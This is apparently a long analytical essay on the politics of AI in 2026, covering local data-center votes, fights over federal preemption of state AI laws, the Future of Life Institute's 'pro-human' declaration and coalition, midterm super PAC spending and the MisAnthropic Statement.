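Harwood's roughly 940 residents learned about a multibillion-dollar data center about three weeks before construction began, according to Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the proposed review. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company. Voters still rejected the review by 325 to 105.

Their measure would not have affected the data center already under construction (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). It would have required future large projects of any kind to get an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings. The mayor argued that this would cost too much for such a small city. The group behind the measure told Minot Daily News that a campaign against it had played a major role in its defeat (*Residents challenge narrative behind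 data center vote*, 2026).

Voters in Grove City, Ohio, approved community-impact standards for large developments, and voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers who want certain tax breaks to provide financial guarantees. These votes are evidence that people will adopt procedures as well as say no. Harwood is one small town, so its vote can't establish a general pattern, and its voters may have seen little point in a rule that came too late for the project they knew about.

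### Why "no" needs no name

A coalition can block something without its members agreeing on why they oppose it. The Teamsters and the LessWrong writer did not have to rank the dangers that concerned them, and a voter in Ohio marks a ballot without giving a reason. Some academics recommend seeking agreement on AI policies without agreement on the reasons for them. Such agreement is easiest to reach when the policy is a refusal, because things stay as they are if it succeeds, and nobody has to say what should happen next.

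In the preemption fight, preserving the status quo also protected the opponents' separate plans. Paxton kept her child-protection law, and California could go on writing rules for frontier models. All of the opponents would have lost if Cruz's clause had passed. The clause in effect united their causes, so they needed a name only for the clause, which some of them called "AI amnesty".

The data center campaigns had a different advantage, in that people didn't need a shared label to care about a generator near a primary school. In Boyle's account, the name "the environment" mattered because each loss was thinly spread, and people needed a reason to care about a lake they had never seen. An umbrella label may therefore be most useful where the harm is distant or hard to see, which is true of only some AI harms.

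The industry seems to think the name of the buildings matters. Rogelberg reports that after the November votes, companies such as OpenAI were scrambling to rebrand the construction programme and offering perks to local residents. Like Cruz's compromise, such offers can satisfy some opponents but not others. A company that pays for its own power supply addresses neighbours' worries about their bills, but does nothing for neighbours who can't sleep or for people who think the models themselves are dangerous.

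### From refusal to rules

The opponents of preemption have not agreed on a federal law to put in its place. Their best test was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model escaping oversight, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

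The coalition again opposed the bill, even though this offer gave AI safety groups much of what they wanted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption, pointing out that states had already done more on child safety and consumer protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies for AI safety, called overriding the states a "generational mistake". Unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

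In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their protections for children and their rules for the companies and people who use AI. In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive.

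A floor comes closest to a positive demand that all these groups could share, because none of them would have to give up a stronger state law to get it. But if a state required audits twice as often as Congress did while exempting more companies, somebody would have to decide whether the state law was more protective, and a union, a privacy group and a researcher on extinction risk could easily disagree. Companies that want a single national rule also have little reason to accept a floor. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither version.

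Trump and much of the industry oppose strong federal rules, and even a coalition with an excellent shared label would have to overcome that opposition. It would therefore be unfair to blame the lack of a federal law on the lack of a label.

Opponents of data centers have gone a little further, mostly by seeking to block construction for longer. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine both want to pause it statewide. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that one research group expects to cost about $3.3 billion. Ending the exemption would please opponents who resent the subsidy, but it wouldn't help those who object to the noise. A pause can satisfy nearly all opponents while it lasts, but legislators will then have to decide what a company must do to be allowed to build.

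## "Pro-human" as the broad label of 2026

The unions, evangelicals and Trump supporters who helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in July 2025 had no common name. Eight months later, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, offered them one when it announced a "pro-human" movement. It also published 33 principles that it had worked out with a similar mix of people.

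### A ban with two conditions

The institute had already brought such people together behind a single demand. In October 2025 it published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement set no time limit and made no other demands, unlike the pause letter, which had called for a six-month pause and a long list of rules.

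The institute's website lists the first signatories beside a later press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the businessman Richard Branson and five Nobel laureates. Signatories could want the ban for different reasons. Bannon thinks wealthy technology interests will use AI to impose what he calls "technofeudalism", according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, while Hinton fears that people will lose control of AI.

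The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but they were not among the first signatories of this one, which called for a ban on the superintelligence their companies were trying to build. Many people in AI ethics had a different reason to stay away. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes them as favouring regulation but often dismissing talk of human-level AI as science fiction or a scam, and people who hold that view have little reason to ask for a ban on superintelligence.

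### Thirty-three principles

The meeting in New Orleans was so secret that its roughly 90 guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited the guests she spoke to and had held an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. She dates the New Orleans meeting to early January, but the institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) gives January 26–28.

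The institute deliberately did not invite the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, told Nguyen that corporate interests had eventually dominated other events because of their size and money. The institute had invited the industry to its 2017 Asilomar conference, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed the 23 principles for AI research that came out of it. Nobody in New Orleans could threaten to walk out on the industry's behalf, as company representatives had reportedly threatened to do in the European Commission's expert group.

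*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published on March 4, 2026, groups its principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Most of the fears that started the field of AI safety appear under the first heading, which repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence and requires an off-switch for powerful systems. The other headings include proposals far from that field's usual concerns. Chatbots would need testing before release, as drugs do, to check whether they make users more suicidal. AI companies could not receive government bailouts, and executives could face criminal penalties for causing catastrophic harm.

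The organisations that signed include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, signed too. By early December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed the declaration.

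The Future of Life Institute at first also listed the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, as a signatory to its *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and then had to correct itself. The actual signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, which published a supplement supporting the "spirit" of the principles and adding eight demands of its own. The other signatories likewise agree only with the spirit of the principles.

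The movement seems more organized than spontaneous. The Future of Life Institute convened the meeting, wrote the preamble, ran a poll on the principles and started an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", with a budget of up to $8 million and an initial run in five states. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, told the meeting that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and that a statement could only inspire one.

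The quick agreement surprised Allen, and even the least popular position in the declaration won approval from 94% of those present. But the organisers had chosen the guests, so a high figure was likely. The poll has a similar weakness. Of 1,004 likely voters, 80% chose human control with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI, but few people would turn down human control when they give up nothing for it. A harder question would have made them weigh that control against a later cure for a disease or a Chinese lead. The poll also measured support for the principles, not the name "pro-human".

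### A coalition with nearly the same name

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body with more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which also signed the declaration. The steering committee includes Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and Omidyar, a philanthropic organisation. The Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital, AI Safety Asia and Americans for Responsible Innovation are among the members.

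These are mostly policy and research groups, with fewer ties to churches and unions than the declaration's signatories have. The coalition plans to build its own "stack", or set of connected technologies, for AI that is "safe, open, and fair". It wants to create demand for such products and to work with governments other than the American and Chinese ones. One of its projects develops campaigns around messages "proven to move people from concern to action", so at least some of the people behind the label study framing professionally. "Pro-human" therefore already covers both people who want to stop a technology and people who want to sell a better version of it.

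### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, 2026, the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) puts attendance at several hundred. The speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon, the actor Ashley Judd and the Archbishop of San Francisco, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the ban on state laws, also spoke, as did Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears.

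Sanders and Bannon agreed about who was to blame. Sanders told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want serious guardrails, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But they disagreed about almost every remedy. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and the rest of the industry before turning to rules at home. Sanders was preparing a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, while Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted Trump to act alone.

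Each man's plan would get in the way of the other's. A government trying to isolate China's AI industry will find it harder to sign a treaty with Beijing, and a treaty might require the two countries to share information that Bannon wants to keep from China. Unlike the American peace groups of the 1980s, the pro-human speakers agreed on whom to blame, but they had no common remedy.

### Whom the name lets in

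"Safety" and "ethics" both name research fields with their own experts. A pastor who worries that teenagers confide in chatbots instead of their families does not obviously belong in either. The declaration says AI should not replace family, friendship and faith communities, so this pastor can sign it without technical knowledge of AI. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, found that her union's rules for AI in schools closely resembled the institute's views. She told Nguyen that the two had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". This is frame bridging, and it is the best evidence that the pro-human project connected people who would otherwise have worked apart. It is less clear that the name connected them, because Weingarten also spent months talking with Tegmark.

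The declaration's omissions may have helped it as much as its contents. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the 33 principles, although AI ethics began with those problems. Conservatives had spent two years attacking "woke AI", and some of them would probably have refused to sign a demand for fairness between races. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added the subject in its supplement, which warns of discriminatory outcomes and asks for protection of workers' civil rights. Someone wrongly arrested because of a faulty face match could still appeal to the principles on liability and human oversight, but no principle names bias, the main grievance.

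The declaration opposes companies and governments engaged in a "race to replace" people, first as carers and companions and then in most jobs. Its preamble also mentions an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies went further and accused both Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres had made a similar charge with their acronym TESCREAL, but they aimed it at much of the AI safety camp as well. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known living transhumanist, backed the Future of Life Institute's 2017 principles. The institute, which belongs to the safety camp, was therefore making an accusation against companies that critics had made against its own side.

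The label puts off people who think some future AI system might have interests of its own, because one of the declaration's principles is that nobody should grant AI systems legal personhood or design them to deserve it. Few other people would object to being called pro-human, so the label is easy to adopt. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has signed the declaration, although the organisers kept his industry out of the drafting. He has argued publicly against building AI that seems to be a person, so he may sincerely agree with much of it. But in November 2025 he also announced a team at Microsoft to develop what he called "humanist superintelligence", and the declaration would prohibit superintelligence for now. Signatories evidently have considerable room to differ from the declaration while supporting its general aims.

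### What the principles leave open

The declaration does not mention open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Its principle against AI monopolies supports open models, because they let small companies compete with large ones. But it also calls for operators to be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and developers cannot shut down copies running on other people's computers. Signatories most worried about monopoly would reach the opposite conclusion about open models from those most worried about loss of control.

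The principles include little on work. They say that AI's benefits should be shared broadly and that decisions about transforming work need democratic support, but they do not mention unions or collective bargaining, which the AFL-CIO Tech Institute lists first among its additional demands. Unions also disagree among themselves. Gage, whose guide to the politics of AI came out in several editions during 2026, points out that the building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, that actors and writers are fighting over consent and pay for training data, and that the AFL-CIO has not combined these positions into one.

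Speech is harder still, because the declaration defends free speech and also calls on companies to stop exploiting children through emotional attachment to chatbots. A company has to know which users are children before it can treat them differently. Gage finds that child-safety groups such as Fairplay favour age checks, while civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation call them an identity checkpoint on the internet. Members of both could sign the principle on children and then lobby against each other over the bill.

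The declaration also combines a ban with rules. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public agreed to it, but the declaration does not specify who would decide whether they had agreed. Most of the other principles assume that companies will keep selling AI and require them to do so honestly. People who want the whole industry to stop and people who want better chatbots can therefore both sign, but the extent of their disagreement will become clear when someone drafts a law.

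### Objections from several sides

Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he could not foresee any political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. Humans First, a closely related group where Joe Allen is a senior fellow, was already facing some opposition. It met that March in a New York church with supporters of both Trump and Sanders-style politics. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that half an hour into one meeting, David Sacks, then a leading White House adviser on AI, called the group "a censorship power play" on social media.

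Critics on the left objected to working with Trump supporters, whom Spitfire News found all over the group's social media accounts. Spitfire News also noted that the group's organisers in Manhattan mostly avoided discussing age checks and digital identity, which might have divided their audience. The organisers replied that the group was non-partisan. A month after the church meeting, however, Humans First became an organisation for "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the joint group had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right work differently and "our lexicon is different".

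Humans First is one small group, and its failure does not mean a looser alliance will fail too. It may even help explain why the declaration has held up better. Signing takes little time and does not require Weingarten and Bannon to work together, whereas members of a single organisation have to agree every week on what to post and whom to invite.

Some Trump supporters suspected the opposite, that liberals were behind the effort. Humans First had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to effective altruism. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, said the group had merely put a new "wrapper" on an old product. Kremer answered that the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy. Both can be right, since donors worried about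 extinction did help start the group, and Kremer says she came to it because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. Members may not share a funder's motives, but they should know about the money when they join.

The declaration addresses most of the AI ethics camp's objection that alarm about superintelligence distracts from present harms, because most of its principles concern children, privacy, liability and market power in ways that apply to systems already on sale. It does much less to address the complaint about discrimination, because it omits the subject.

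Industry's supporters say the movement would delay enormous benefits. The techno-optimists described by The American Conservative expect AI to bring cures for diseases and much faster growth. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent human-level AI as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". The declaration's signatories can reply that they want AI tools for health and prosperity and would ban only one kind of system, which leaves a disagreement about whether the cures require that kind of system. Krishnan's point has weakened with time. Curi notes that, on the weekend before the assembly, some of the most powerful people in the industry endorsed slowing down.

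### One word in four mouths

"Pro-human" has not replaced "safety", which even the movement's own speakers still use. Weingarten, for example, hoped that politicians would promise to make "safety as important as innovation". But listeners will interpret that promise differently. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that by mid-2024 everyone claimed to support AI safety, much as everyone supports "election integrity".

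Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people who shape AI policy into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. None is called "pro-human", although four or five have members who signed the declaration or could. In her guide, "safety" means preventing extinction to AI Safety, preventing bias to AI Ethics and protecting children to MAGA Populists. The Tech Right takes the word as a sign that established companies are trying to get regulators to shut out their rivals. "Accountability" also varies in meaning, from testing models for AI Safety to antitrust cases and subpoenas for AI Populists, who care most about who holds power.

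Suppose a senator promises "accountability for AI safety" at a town hall. A researcher expects tests for dangerous capabilities, a mother expects limits on chatbots for children, and a union organiser expects an investigation of Meta. All three may applaud, but the senator will probably disappoint at least two of them.

### Who paid for "safety" in the 2026 elections

The confusion had practical consequences in the midterm elections of November 2026. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $72.3 million on races because of AI. The campaign finance tracker that Gage uses divides them into "pro-innovation" groups, which spent $27.9 million, and "pro-safety" groups, which spent $44.4 million. She objects that these labels hide who is behind each side.

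| Network | Tag | Main backers | What they want | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Pro-innovation | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | One federal law overriding the states | Lost three competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Pro-safety | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
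| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Pro-safety | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for politicians | Every candidate they opposed lost |

A voter could not have told whether a "pro-safety" advertisement came from a network that had received $40 million from an AI company or from one that wants candidates to be ashamed of such money. People at OpenAI also gave to both sides. Its president helped fund Leading the Future, and an OpenAI employee was the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance as of September.

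The two populist groups boasted a record of 11 for 11, but Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups defeated ten people. Most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and the national swing cannot explain his defeat.

Public First's results are more informative, because it spent money from the same sources, for the same cause, on candidates of both parties. Party mattered far more than the pro-innovation or pro-safety tag. Gage names nine candidates Public First backed. All four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In one Florida district, the pro-innovation network backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, who beat the Republican backed by the pro-safety network.

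Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so party differences don't affect the comparison. In the primary for New York's 12th district, pro-safety groups spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written a state law on advanced AI. That was more than twice the $8.2 million a pro-innovation group spent against him, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%. Lasher also had about $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who gave no reason connected with AI for his support. The pro-safety spending may still have narrowed Bores's loss.

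None of these groups campaigned as "pro-human". The Future of Life Institute itself could not, because its tax status bars it from backing candidates.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of quietly weakening its commitments. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The title, a pun on hating humanity, casts Anthropic in much the same role as the declaration gives to companies that want to replace people.

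The signatories are an even stranger mix than the declaration's. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, and Max Tegmark want to stop the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Torres signed alongside people whom the acronym TESCREAL describes. Other signatories include Thomas Metzinger, who had fought for red lines in Europe, and Tim Estes, who chairs a group that spent money to support Republicans friendly to the industry. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. In *Not a safe AI company*, Constantin (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, as saying that the signatories disagree "on almost everything".

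They could sign together because the statement names a culprit but proposes no particular remedy. An accelerationist may dislike Anthropic for seeking regulation that would burden its competitors, while a safety researcher may dislike it for moving too fast. The center's 2023 sentence about extinction named a danger but no culprit. Both texts attracted an impressive group of signatories, and neither specified what legislators should do.

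The statement is also part of a dispute over who may use the word "safety", like the one Eric Drexler lost over "nanotechnology". Its introduction says that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing towards superintelligence, but singles out Anthropic as the only one that presents itself as a safety company. A firm that made no such claim could behave just as recklessly and escape this criticism. That seems unfair to Anthropic, but a public promise also gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. The main complaint in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is the gap between the company's branding and its conduct.

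Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better for developers who worry about safety to be among the leaders. Whether that is true depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic slowed down, which the statement does not discuss. The company had already had to defend a draft bill, leaked in October, against the charge of self-serving regulation. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put ideas it had published months earlier into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill shows what it would settle for, and that these terms were poor.

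Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, the largest first sale of shares on record.

### Laws and votes so far

No law seems to have passed yet because of the "pro-human" label. Sanders and Casar had planned to introduce their ban on superintelligence in late September, and in December Sanders was still asking Congress for one. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, but she had plenty of other reasons to do so. Leaders of the AI companies had endorsed a slowdown a few days before the assembly, and there had been several alarming cyberattacks carried out with AI.

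Organisers have pushed for specific policies. A group from Humans First went to the Florida House speaker's office to demand a vote on a bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have companion chatbot accounts. The state senate had passed it, but Spitfire News reports that the speaker said the House would not vote on it. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists signed a Humans First letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. They signed as conservatives, after the group had given up on a joint movement.

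This loose alliance won its largest victories without the label. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state laws before anyone had announced a pro-human movement. Voters who rejected data centers in 2026 were often angry about electricity bills and noise, which the declaration does not mention. The teachers' union negotiated directly with Microsoft and won the company's promise not to train AI on students' data.

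Weingarten's union could by itself press lawmakers on child safety, but she expects lawmakers to be more nervous if churches, other unions and some conservatives make the same demand. For that to work, each group has to refuse a deal that satisfies only itself. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill they have wanted for years.
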